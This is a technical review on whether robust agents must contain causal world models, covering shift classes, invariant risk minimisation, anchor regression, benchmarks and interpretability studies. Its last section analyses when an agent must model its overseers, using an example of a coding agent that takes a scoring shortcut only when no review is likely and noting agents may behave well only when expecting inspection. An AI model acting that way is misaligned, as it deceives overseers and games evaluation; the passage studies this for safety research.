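We can infer a fact about the environment from the agent's choices if the fact holds in every model in this set. If something is true in only some of the models, the agent could be wrong about it and still do just as well under the shifts in Σ.

Theorem 1 implies that, for the full class of shifts and zero regret, the set almost always has one member, at least with respect to the ancestors of utility. Removing a shift from Σ removes a condition, so the set can only stay the same or grow.

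### The guessing task with shifts on X only

Suppose the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions on X, but we don't know how it would respond to interventions on Y. It sees nothing before it guesses. If X is 1 with probability s, then Y=0 has probability 0.7 − 0.6s, so the agent guesses 0 when s is below 1/3 and 1 when s is above 1/3.

An investigator can find this threshold by mixing do(X=0) with do(X=1). In a mixture of the original environment and do(X=0), the switch comes when the original environment has weight 2/3. X=1 must have probability 1/3 at that point, so its probability in the original environment is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5.

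This settles how common each value of X is, but gives only one equation for Y's table. Let a be P(Y=0 | X=0) and b be P(Y=0 | X=1). The two guesses are equally good when s = 1/3, so

2a + b = 1.5

The true values, 0.7 and 0.1, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.6 and 0.3. The value of a can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

Now suppose the agent meets a new kind of shift, which applies do(X=0) with probability 0.8 and do(Y=1) with probability 0.2. The table shows what agents with different beliefs would do.

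| Believed P(Y=0 given X=0) | Believed P(Y=0 given X=1) | Switch under shifts on X, P(X=1) = | Believed P(Y=0) under the new shift | Guess | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.1 (true) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.12 |

All five agents make no mistakes under shifts on X, but two of them fail under the new shift. Other mixtures can cause more regret. If do(X=1) is mixed with do(Y=0), the agent that believes the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 can have a regret of nearly 0.29, and an agent that believes both are close to 0.5 can have a regret approaching 0.8.

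In all the compatible models except the endpoint where a and b are both 0.5, X affects Y, and Y=0 is more likely when X is 0. So the agent's choices establish the direction and sign of the effect but not its size.

Even this much requires the agent to have zero regret. If its regret may be as high as 0.1, the set also includes environments in which X has no effect on Y and Y=0 always has a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Neither guess is then better than the other by more than 0.1, so any behaviour keeps regret within the 0.1 limit. With shifts on X alone, no positive regret bound δ is small enough to make the arrow from X to Y certain, whereas any δ below about 0.23 was enough with the full shift class.

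By contrast, the investigator learns the size of the effect gradually, by adding shifts. If the agent guesses 0 under the new shift, a must be at least 0.625, which rules out half of the range. With ten well-chosen shifts, the investigator could find a to within about 0.0002.

The investigator could also find a and b from data collected in the original environment, without intervening on Y. Suppose the investigator sees that the agent's usual guess of 1 is right 60% of the time. Y=0 must then have a probability of 0.4, so a + b = 0.8. Together with the earlier equation, this gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.1.

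### When the agent can see the cause

If the agent can see X, its best policy is to guess the value of X. This is optimal under every shift on X, because 0.7 is above one half and 0.1 is below it. The agent doesn't need to know which shift has occurred.

The agent's choices now establish much less. They show that a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.5, which leaves a quarter of all possible pairs of values, and they don't show how common X=0 is. They still show that X causes Y, because in the reversed network, where Y causes X, copying X would have a regret of 0.2 under do(X=0).

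This simple policy works because interventions on X don't alter how Y depends on X. The same holds for any number of causes. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states the result for linear models. If a predictor must use one fixed formula and faces every possible intervention on variables other than Y, the formula with the smallest worst-case error uses the true causal coefficients. Such a predictor must contain the direct causes of Y and their effects on Y, but it needs no information about how those causes affect each other.

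Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for the causes of a variable Y by comparing training environments that differ through interventions on other variables. It searches for inputs whose relationship with Y is the same in every environment. Its success depends on whether the environments differ in enough ways to rule out inputs that only seem stable.

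### How many environments are enough

Invariant risk minimisation extends the method to deep learning, where the relevant features are not given in advance. The system learns a representation Φ of its inputs and a classifier β that uses it. The aim is to

minimise the average of R_e(Φ, β) over the training environments, subject to β being the best classifier for Φ in every environment e

where R_e is the expected loss in environment e.

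Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this succeeds. In their model, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while the relationship between environmental features and the label varies. The system receives a function of all these features and has unlimited data from E environments.

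Let d_e be the number of environmental features. If the function is linear and E is greater than d_e, then under mild conditions every solution uses only invariant features and is optimal for all possible environments. If E is d_e or less, and the environments are different enough, there is a solution that also uses environmental features and has a lower training loss, so the method will prefer it.

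For example, suppose there are two hospitals, the two labels are equally common, and every feature has random noise with a variance of 1. One invariant feature averages 0.5 times the label. Two environmental features average 1 and 0.2 times the label in the first hospital, and 0.2 and 1 times the label in the second.

Each environmental feature is visibly unstable on its own, but their sum averages 1.2 times the label in both hospitals, so it looks invariant. A classifier that uses the sum and the invariant feature is right 84% of the time in both, compared with 69% for the invariant feature alone. In a third hospital where both environmental relationships are reversed, its accuracy falls to 32%. If the third hospital had been in the training data, no combination of the environmental features would have passed the test.

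Each additional environment removes one unreliable combination. With ten environmental features, a predictor can still depend on ten independent combinations after one environment, one after ten, and none after eleven. The guarantee holds only from the eleventh environment onward, because a single remaining combination may be enough to make the predictor fail.

The original paper, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), gives a more demanding condition, in which the number of environments needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. It calls this result pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in its experiments. It suggests that in those problems only a representation that captured the causal relationship could pass the test in two different environments.

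When the features combine non-linearly, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on all but a tiny share of the training data, at most

exp( −d_e × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8 )

where ε, which must be above 1, sets how large a region around each training environment the match covers. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, the share is about four in a million. In environments far enough from all the training ones, the same predictor behaves almost entirely like one trained in the ordinary way, and it does much worse than chance if the environmental relationships are strongly reversed. This proves that such a predictor exists and scores well in training. It doesn't prove that a real training run would find it, but a tester who looked only at the training environments would have little chance of noticing.

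Even a perfect invariant predictor may lack some causal knowledge. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that their model would be equally valid whether the invariant features caused the label or the label caused them. A predictor that ignores all the environmental features can therefore be robust to every change in them without containing any information about which is the cause, the invariant features or the label.

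### Shifts of limited size

The causal coefficients are the safest choice when shifts can be arbitrarily large, but most real shifts are limited. Anchor regression is designed for this case. It uses a variable A, called an anchor, that nothing else in the model affects and that accounts for some of the variation in the training data, such as the hospital a record came from. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise

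E[(part of the error that A doesn't explain)²] + γ × E[(part of the error that A explains)²]

where the error is Y − Xb and both parts come from linear regression on A. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. Raising it puts more weight on errors that vary with the anchor.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this sum equals the largest expected squared error over a particular set of shifts. A shift adds a vector v to the variables, and the set contains every v for which

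vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

Here M describes how the anchor affects each variable, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The predictor is protected against shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to a size that grows with √γ.

In their main example, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise

The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms have a variance of 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1. Ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.67, because a high X is also a sign of a high H. For a general γ, the coefficient works out as

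b = (4 + γ) / (2 + γ)

After a shift, a fixed number t replaces A in the equation for X. The next table shows the expected squared error of four predictors.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| γ = 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

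The predictor with γ = 5 has the smallest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2. The causal coefficient has a lower error only when t exceeds about 3.5. The predictor's coefficient differs from the true causal effect by 2/(2 + γ), so it approaches the causal effect smoothly as γ increases to cover larger shifts.

An agent could therefore be as robust as possible to moderate shifts while using a number that isn't the causal effect. It doesn't even need to be able to work out the causal effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow the anchor to affect Y or H directly. The training data then no longer determine the causal effect, but the guarantee about shifts still holds.

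### Small error and small regret

"Robust" has a different meaning in the 2024 theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for each shift, whereas anchor regression limits the error of one fixed formula. If an agent in the example above is told t, it can subtract t from X to get a better estimate of H. Its best prediction is then 2X − t, which has an error of 3 for every t. By the theorem's standard, the causal coefficient therefore has a regret of 2 in every environment, even though its error never changes.

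The informed agent's formula also reveals the causal effect. If X and t both rise by 1, the prediction rises by 2 − 1 = 1, which is the effect of X on Y. This is true however narrow the range of t, so if the agent is optimal and the relationships are linear, the investigator can still find the effect when the shifts are limited in size.

If the agent is allowed some regret, its causal knowledge must become gradually more accurate as the range of t grows. Suppose it gets the coefficient on X right, but its squared error may exceed the minimum by up to 0.01. If shifts never exceed 0.1, its coefficient on t can be wrong by as much as 1, so it could ignore t altogether. If shifts can be as large as 5, the coefficient can be wrong by at most 0.02.

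### Shifts in a new direction

Knowing the effect of X on Y is not enough to make an agent robust to shifts in another cause of Y that the anchor never moved. In the same example, adding t to H increases a predictor's squared error by (3 − b)² × t². This is 4t² for the causal coefficient but only about 1.8t² for ordinary least squares, whose larger coefficient on X captures more of the change in H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the causal coefficient does worse than the other three predictors for hidden shifts of every size.

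Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study what any algorithm can achieve when the training shifts leave several models possible. They call two models observationally equivalent if both produce the same training distributions, and measure a predictor by its

worst-case robust risk = largest expected loss over all possible true models, and over all allowed shifts in each

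The lowest value that any predictor can reach is a limit on robustness that no cleverer algorithm can get around.

Suppose a predictor has an input X₂ that never shifted in training. In the training data, Y rises by 1.5 on average for each unit of X₂, but a hidden common cause may account for some of this. Background knowledge puts the true effect between 1 and 2. If X₂ later shifts by t, a predictor with coefficient b has an extra squared error of (true effect − b)² × t². Choosing b = 1.5 limits this error to 0.25t², and any other b has a larger worst-case error.

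With unlimited data, even a tiny shift in X₂ during training would have removed this uncertainty, because the average of Y would have moved by the true effect times the shift. A small shift gives only a rough estimate of that effect when data are limited.

Kostin and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, existing robust methods are not the best possible in such cases. In their tests on gene-expression data, the gap between the existing methods' error and the lowest achievable error widened as more of the test data came from unseen environments. Their own method, which accounts for the uncertainty, performed better than the existing ones.

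### Predicting an agent under an unmet shift

So far the question has been how well an agent could do under new shifts. An observer may also want to predict what it will do, whether or not that is a good idea. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on such predictions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. They call such an agent grounded. (The 2024 theorem derives a causal model from the agent's success, whereas here the existence of one is an assumption.)

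The observer sees the decisions and their results in training, and wants to know whether the agent will avoid decision d* after an intervention that sets some variables to z. Suppose each decision either succeeds or fails, and the agent has no inputs. The observer can be sure that the agent will prefer another decision d to d* if and only if

P_d(z and success) + P_d*(z and failure) − 1 > 0

where the subscript shows which decision the agent took in training. If the condition fails for every alternative d, there are compatible models in which d* is the best decision and others in which it isn't. (The published formula also covers agents that observe something before they decide.)

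Suppose an observer wants to predict the agent's guess under do(X=0) in the guessing task, knowing only that the agent is grounded in the original environment. In 35% of rounds, X was 0 and a guess of 0 would have been right. These are also the only rounds with X=0 in which a guess of 1 would have been wrong, so the left side is 0.35 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.3. The observer therefore can't be sure that the agent will guess 0.

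If X had been 0 in a larger share r of the training rounds, the left side would have been 1.4r − 1, which is positive when r is above 5/7. This threshold equals the switching point between do(X=0) and do(Y=1) because forcing X to 0 changes nothing in rounds where X was already 0, and in the worst case Y is 1 in all the remaining rounds, as under do(Y=1).

The bound is this wide because it allows for hidden common causes. If the observer knew there were none, the probability of Y=0 under do(X=0) would be either 0.7, if X causes Y, or 0.4, if it doesn't. Bellot and colleagues likewise find that assumptions about where hidden causes are make an agent more predictable.

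The bound applies, for example, to a medical AI system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments and then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has set to a particular level. According to the system's internal model, treatment 1 could be better than treatment 0 by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In training, only 40% of patients had that blood pressure, and the treatments didn't affect it. The first two terms of the condition could therefore never add up to more than 0.8, and no set of training results would have made the system predictable.

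If the system's beliefs are only approximately right, the uncertainty grows smoothly with the error. When those beliefs may differ from the training distribution by 0.1 in total variation distance, the possible disadvantage of treatment 1 rises from 0.4 to about 0.55, and that of treatment 0 from 0.8 to about 0.88. An observer who has watched the system in several environments can use the tightest bound that any pair of them provides.

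Which decisions an observer can rule out depends sharply on what the agent knows about the shift. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about the causes of blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. Some data from the new environment can help, but not always enough. In their example, the observer learns that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, and still can't rule out either treatment.

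The planner that Ceriscioli and Mohan describe has a related weakness, because it considers only a fixed list of shifts. It gives every other shift a probability of zero, which Bayesian updating can never raise. If an unlisted shift occurs, the planner may keep attributing the evidence to the listed shift that fits best, even if that shift fits poorly.

### Which smaller classes would be enough

Richens and Everitt expected agents with limited robustness to have partial causal knowledge, and the examples above support this. They call a set of queries about interventions L2-complete if the answers are enough to answer every other query about interventions. (L2 is the second level of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, above observational questions.) By Theorem 1, an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions are L2-complete, at least for the ancestors of utility. Richens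 and Everitt left open which other sets are L2-complete.

The proof requires robustness to only a small part of the full class of shifts, and the guessing task requires even less. In that task, if an agent is optimal under all mixtures of interventions on X and under the mixtures of do(X=0) with do(Y=1), that is enough to recover the whole model.

The guessing task has three unknown probabilities, and each switching point provides one equation, so determining them generally requires at least three switching points. Even a large number of shifts may not be enough, because the infinitely many mixtures of interventions on X together provide only two independent equations.

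An agent that has met only a finite list of shifts leaves more uncertainty about the causal model, because each choice shows only which decision is better. Suppose an agent guesses correctly under all 16 joint interventions in the guessing task, but nobody has tested it on mixtures. Its guesses show that X causes Y, and about 5% of the possible values for the three probabilities in a model with that arrow fit those guesses. More shifts would rule out more values, but no finite list could leave just one possible value for each probability. A few shifts can therefore settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether an arrow exists, but estimating the probabilities more precisely requires a longer list.

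*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) shows a similar pattern for training data. It considers records of experts who act at random with probability σ. If σ is zero, a learner can't use the records to separate the effects of the experts' actions from the hidden intentions behind them. Any positive σ makes this possible in principle, under the paper's other assumptions. The paper's bound on a learned model's error in new conditions is then proportional to 1/√σ, so halving the bound requires quadrupling σ.

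No training method can guarantee low regret under the full class of shifts unless the available data determine the causal model. *General agents contain world models* reaches a similar conclusion about goals, that nothing can guarantee an agent will succeed at long tasks where learning an accurate model of the environment is infeasible. An agent may still do well under the particular shifts or goals it meets.

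## Whether deployed agents meet the conditions

The theorems apply to a system only if it meets all of their premises. The table below checks the eight premises of the 2024 theorems against four kinds of system: an image classifier, a chat model, a software agent that runs commands or operates a computer, and a robot policy, which turns sensor readings into movements. The answers are judgements about typical systems, and individual systems may differ.

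| Premise | Image classifier | Chat model | Software agent | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift class | No. Training varies things like noise and cropping, not every cause of the image. | Unknown. A prompt can describe almost any change, but testers try few of them. | No. Tests cover many tasks but rarely change one environment systematically. | No. Simulators vary friction or lighting, but not every variable in every combination. |
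| Knowledge of the shift | No. It receives only the image. | Sometimes. A user can describe the change. | Partly. It can read logs and run checks, but may overlook a change. | Rarely. It has to infer the change from its sensors. |
| Low regret | No. It gives the same image the same label after every shift. | Unknown. Many questions have no best answer that testers can score. | No. It still fails many long tasks. | No. Unfamiliar objects and rooms still cause failures. |
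| Known and fixed utility | Mostly. A label is right or wrong. | No. People disagree about what makes a good answer. | Partly. Automated tests measure only some of what users want. | Partly. Designers choose the reward, but may leave out things they care about. |
| Unmediated decision | Yes. A label doesn't change what it describes. | For factual questions. Advice changes what people do. | No. Commands change files and settings. | No. Movements change the robot's surroundings. |
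| Domain dependence | Usually, unless the image alone settles the right label. | Usually. The best answer depends on facts the model can't see. | Usually. The right command depends on hidden settings. | Usually. The right movement depends on unseen weights and friction. |
| "Almost all" environments | Probably. Exact cancellation is unlikely in natural images. | Unclear. People adjust to each other, which can hide causes. | Doubtful. Programs follow exact rules. | Doubtful. Controllers cancel disturbances on purpose. |
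| The variables | Unclear. Nobody has a full list of what causes an image. | No. A conversation can be about anything. | Possible in a closed test environment, but not on the open internet. | Only approximately. Most quantities are continuous. |

No system meets every premise. The shift class and low regret are the hardest to meet, and a classifier with fixed weights logically cannot meet both. It uses one policy for every shift, and as explained earlier, no such policy has low regret under the full class. For example, suppose one shift makes every patient healthy and another makes every patient ill, but both give every patient the same chest X-ray. A classifier that sees only the X-ray can't tell these shifts apart, and more training would not help. The classifier may still be robust to a smaller class of shifts, but then only the weaker conclusions of the previous section apply.

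Robots have a similar difficulty, although they can gather evidence as they act. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes a general-purpose agent's aim as maximizing expected reward, averaged over environments and tasks, and does not assume that the agent knows which environment it is in. The 2024 theorems instead assume that the agent knows the shift and that its largest regret is bounded.

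Software agents and robots also change their environments. The extended theorem covers agents that do this, but it requires them to be optimal under every shift, which no trained system is. The general-agents theorem allows mistakes but requires that the agent see the whole state and that all its actions be reversible. A software agent fails both conditions because it sees only a few files at a time and can delete one that has no backup.

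### Telling a model what has changed

A chat model comes closest to the informed agent when a user only describes the shift, for example by writing "someone has forced X to 0" in the guessing task. The model then has to supply the probability of Y=0 from what it has already learned.

If the user instead pastes in 20 values of Y from the shifted environment, the model can guess whichever value is more common. That would be the better guess about 97% of the time, even if the model knew nothing about X. A model that can run experiments needs even less information at the start. So good performance after a shift is evidence of stored causal knowledge only if the prompt and tools don't supply that knowledge.

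Some developers now train language models to predict what an environment will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two models trained on more than 10 million records of interactions in seven domains, including terminals, websites and Android phones. Given the history and the agent's next action, each model predicts what the agent will see. The prompt can also describe altered conditions, so the model can be told about an intervention.

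In one example, the prompt describes an attempt to install a large software package on a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. It also specifies that the download will succeed, that unpacking will fail, and which error message will appear. The model therefore has to produce a realistic terminal session, but doesn't have to work out the main consequences of the lack of space. A better test of causal knowledge would leave those consequences out of the prompt.

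*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that its models predict these environments better than frontier models do, and that this training improves agents on seven benchmarks. It cites the general-agents theorem to support the idea that predicting results before acting should help. However, the theorem concerns information that a competent agent's policy already contains, and doesn't imply that adding a separate predictor would improve the agent. The evidence for that has to come from the benchmarks.

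Other experiments test whether models that predict well under ordinary conditions also predict the effects of interventions. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, changed part of a simulated state, such as an object's position or velocity, and recalculated the next state. Each model had to pick the correct next state from a set of candidates. On a problem with three bodies that attract each other by gravity, one model ranked the correct candidate first 11% of the time. Adding a module that learns a causal graph raised this to 41%, while accuracy on ordinary predictions stayed competitive. This was one of the larger gains, and the average relative improvement on this problem across eight models was about 100%.

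The training data may matter more than a causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* found that having experts act at random more often reduced prediction errors under adversarial policies by up to a factor of about 100. It also found that a causal graph helped when the model observed only part of the state or encountered a new layout, but that a corrupted graph was worse than none.

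### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, game-like environments. A system receives no instructions and must discover each game's rules and aim by acting. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best frontier model scored 0.50% at the March 2026 release. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with another harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

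This is strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at learning how a new environment works, but the score does not bound their regret across a class of shifts.

One reason is that the score is an average, so the largest shortfall could be much bigger than the average one. A system could score 62.7% by playing 62.7% of the games perfectly and failing completely at the rest. An average of 99.9% leaves much less room for such failures. Even that average doesn't establish low regret, because the benchmark measures efficiency relative to people, whereas regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy.

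The games are also separate environments, whereas a shift class consists of changes to one environment. Testing the theorem's premise would require intervening systematically on a single game. In a game where a key opens a door, for example, a tester would move the key, jam the door, hide part of the screen, and combine these changes with known probabilities. The tester would then tell the system about each change and measure its regret without letting it practise.

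In the current benchmark, the system learns from the game while it plays. It resembles the trial-and-error agent, which can adapt to a shift without knowing the relevant causal relations beforehand. Current systems probably build some model of the game as they play, since blind trial and error would take too many actions, but the score can't show how much of that model they had before the game began.

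In the 2024 theorems, an agent is a map from shifts to policies, and here the model and harness together determine that map. If a harness keeps a record of what has happened in a game, some of the information behind a good policy may be in that record rather than in the neural network.

### Reliability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by the time a skilled person would take. In late 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but tasks of only about 27 minutes at 80%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the 50% figure to 5 hours 20 minutes.

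Low regret would require much higher success rates. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Extending the line through the two original figures gives a 99% time horizon of about seven seconds. This is too far outside the data to be a serious estimate, but it shows how misleading a 50% time horizon would be as a measure of dependable performance.

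An 80% success rate is also only an average across tasks. The agent might have an 80% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on four-fifths of them and always fail on the rest. The time horizon doesn't distinguish these cases.

Cifuentes's version of the general-agents theorem for agents that randomise gives no error bound at a failure rate of 50%. At 20%, with goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 could be off by 0.21. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent at a wide range of goals in one environment. METR's tasks come from many environments, so success on them doesn't establish this.

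Reliability is improving quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that METR's 80% time horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. METR put the 50% horizon of the newer Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than that.

### World models in trained networks

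Experiments on small neural networks test more directly whether good predictions require an accurate model of the environment. In an early example, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of turns through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each network had to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far.

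The most accurate network chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan's street plan. The network also did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that its implicit world model was far less coherent than its predictions suggested.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion when they examined the same network's internals and found an accurate map. From the network's activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also inserted the representation of an intersection and then gave the network a turn. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, the representation that grew most was that of the correct next intersection.

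To find out whether the network used this map, they edited its record of the taxi's position so that the taxi appeared to be next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the edit worked in at least one ride, meaning that the network's next turn would have reached the destination from the false position. A separate internal compass pointed towards the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

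Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures to how the network tracks its position. It represents 4,516 intersections in overlapping directions, so activity for one can partly activate another. After many turns on an unusual route, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. The network may then make a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection but is impossible at the taxi's true position. This happened at least once in 25.6% of rides with forced detours. In one common type of failure, removing the interference between intersections cut the probability of an illegal turn by about 80%.

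Poor performance after a shift does not prove that a network lacks causal knowledge. Theorem 3 shows that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies, but a network may have such a model and use it badly. In the taxi experiments, the detours changed the taxi's route but not the streets, so the results don't show whether the network could cope with being told that a street had closed.

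A study of planetary motion gives a clearer example of good prediction without the expected causal model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

The researchers then trained the transformer further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance between them. The transformer's answers fitted a different, meaningless formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the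 correct law every time.

In another test, on a line with five positions, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move. But when the researchers trained it on new tasks that depended only on the current position, it often gave different answers for two sequences of moves that ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48 for treating such sequences alike.

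Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense because they were trained to predict moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes conflicting evidence about these networks. Some researchers found that a network's representations of the board causally affect its predictions, while others found that its world model is fragmented. Both can be true if a network represents the board well enough for most moves but not for every purpose.

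In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the planetary network had failed to learn Newton's law. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances difficult to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

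Their networks still preferred geometry to forces when they could see the previous 100 positions. The researchers could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly, but could read the force less accurately. When they limited a network to the last two positions, the pattern reversed:

| Positions the network can see | Accuracy of the decoded ellipse (R²) | Accuracy of the decoded force (R²) |
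|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

(An R² of 1 means a perfect match.) The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the most accurate network was the one that relied on geometry, and training for accuracy alone would favour it.

An intervention could reverse this advantage. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mix points from both orbits until the old ones dropped out. A network that calculated the force from the last two positions would recover almost immediately. Liu and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that such unfamiliar cases require knowledge of the underlying mechanism. This idea fits the 2024 theorem, under which an agent needs the causal model to cope with interventions but not necessarily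 to predict an undisturbed environment.

### Extracting models from trained agents

The 2024 paper tested its extraction procedure on decisions that were calculated rather than produced by a trained network. *General agents contain world models* recovered transition probabilities from trained agents in the 20-state environment described earlier. But its method works only if the agent accepts the required goals and is reasonably good at achieving them.

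Nayebi gives a version for agents that choose at random. The investigator offers the same choices as in the earlier lever example, between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in n attempts, for each k from 0 to n. If S is the sum of the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k", the estimated transition probability is

(S − ½) / n

With ten pulls of the lever, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" for each k from 0 to 6, so S is 7. The estimate is 6.5/10 = 0.65, and the true value is 0.7.

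This takes 11 queries per transition, or 22,000 for all 2,000 transitions in the 20-state environment. A computer with just 100 independent on-off settings has about 10³⁰ states, so an investigator would have to choose a much simpler description of it, and the recovered model would depend on that choice.

Researchers can easily put these questions to a language model in words. The answers reveal the true probabilities only if the model is good at the bets, and for a software agent, being good at them would include carrying out the chosen plan. Otherwise, the answers may reflect only the model's own probability estimates, or what it has learned to write.

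Hidden information is a further problem because, as Nayebi points out, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, so good performance may not determine which dynamics are real. It can determine part of the agent's memory, since an agent with low enough average regret must distinguish between two histories that call for clearly different bets. This holds only for bets that the evaluation includes, because no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test.

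### Whether an agent must model its overseers

The 2024 theorem does not imply that a sufficiently capable agent must have a causal model of its overseers unless their behaviour is a cause of the agent's utility and the agent is robust to shifts in that behaviour. Such a model would matter for safety, because an agent that knows what triggers an inspection could behave well only when it expects one.

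Suppose a coding agent can do a job properly or take a shortcut. Proper work always scores 0.6. The shortcut scores 1 if nobody reviews it and 0 if someone does. Reviewers check 80% of high-risk projects and 10% of ordinary ones, but the agent sees neither the type of project nor whether it will be reviewed. Its choice doesn't affect the chance of a review. The shortcut therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of a review is below 40%.

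If the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, an investigator can recover the reviewers' habits from its choices. If the investigator makes the project high-risk with probability q and otherwise prevents a review, the chance of a review is 0.8q. The agent switches to proper work at q = 0.5, which reveals the 80% figure. Forcing a review instead of preventing one reveals the 10% figure in the same way. Such an agent must know how the type of project affects the chance of a review.

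Small changes to the example remove that conclusion:

- If automated tests determine the score and the reviewers have no effect on it, their behaviour is not a cause of the agent's utility. The agent can be perfectly robust without knowing anything about them.
- If reviewers check every project the agent ever meets, it can always work properly and have zero regret without knowing what would make them stop.
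- If only the mix of project types changes, the agent needs to know that the shortcut stops being worthwhile when more than about 43% of projects are high-risk. It doesn't need to know the two review rates.
- If proper work scores 0.97, an agent that always works properly never has a regret above 0.03, whatever the reviewers do.

Chat models trained on human ratings seem to meet the first condition, because the ratings determine their reward in training. But if the raters follow the same instructions throughout, a model can learn which answers they prefer without learning how their preferences would change under different instructions. The goal the model pursues after training may also not depend on the ratings, as in the earlier examples of goal misgeneralisation.

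An agent's actions often affect oversight, as when a suspicious command triggers a review. This makes the decision mediated, so the 2024 theorem doesn't apply. The extended theorem assumes the investigator already knows the direct effects of the agent's actions, so it can't establish that the agent has learned which of its actions attract scrutiny. That knowledge is probably the part of the agent's causal model that matters most for safety.

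The general-agents theorem could cover such effects if the overseers were part of the environment's state and the agent were good at achieving goals that involved them. But the theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change, and overseers may change their procedures after an incident. It also excludes irreversible events, such as permanently shutting the agent down.

Nayebi's results suggest the more limited conclusion that low average regret can force an agent to keep track of which regime it is in when tasks come from several regimes that require different choices. If monitoring changes the best choice, an agent that does well on both monitored and unmonitored tasks may need an internal signal of whether a task is monitored. It wouldn't necessarily need to know who the overseers are or what makes them act.

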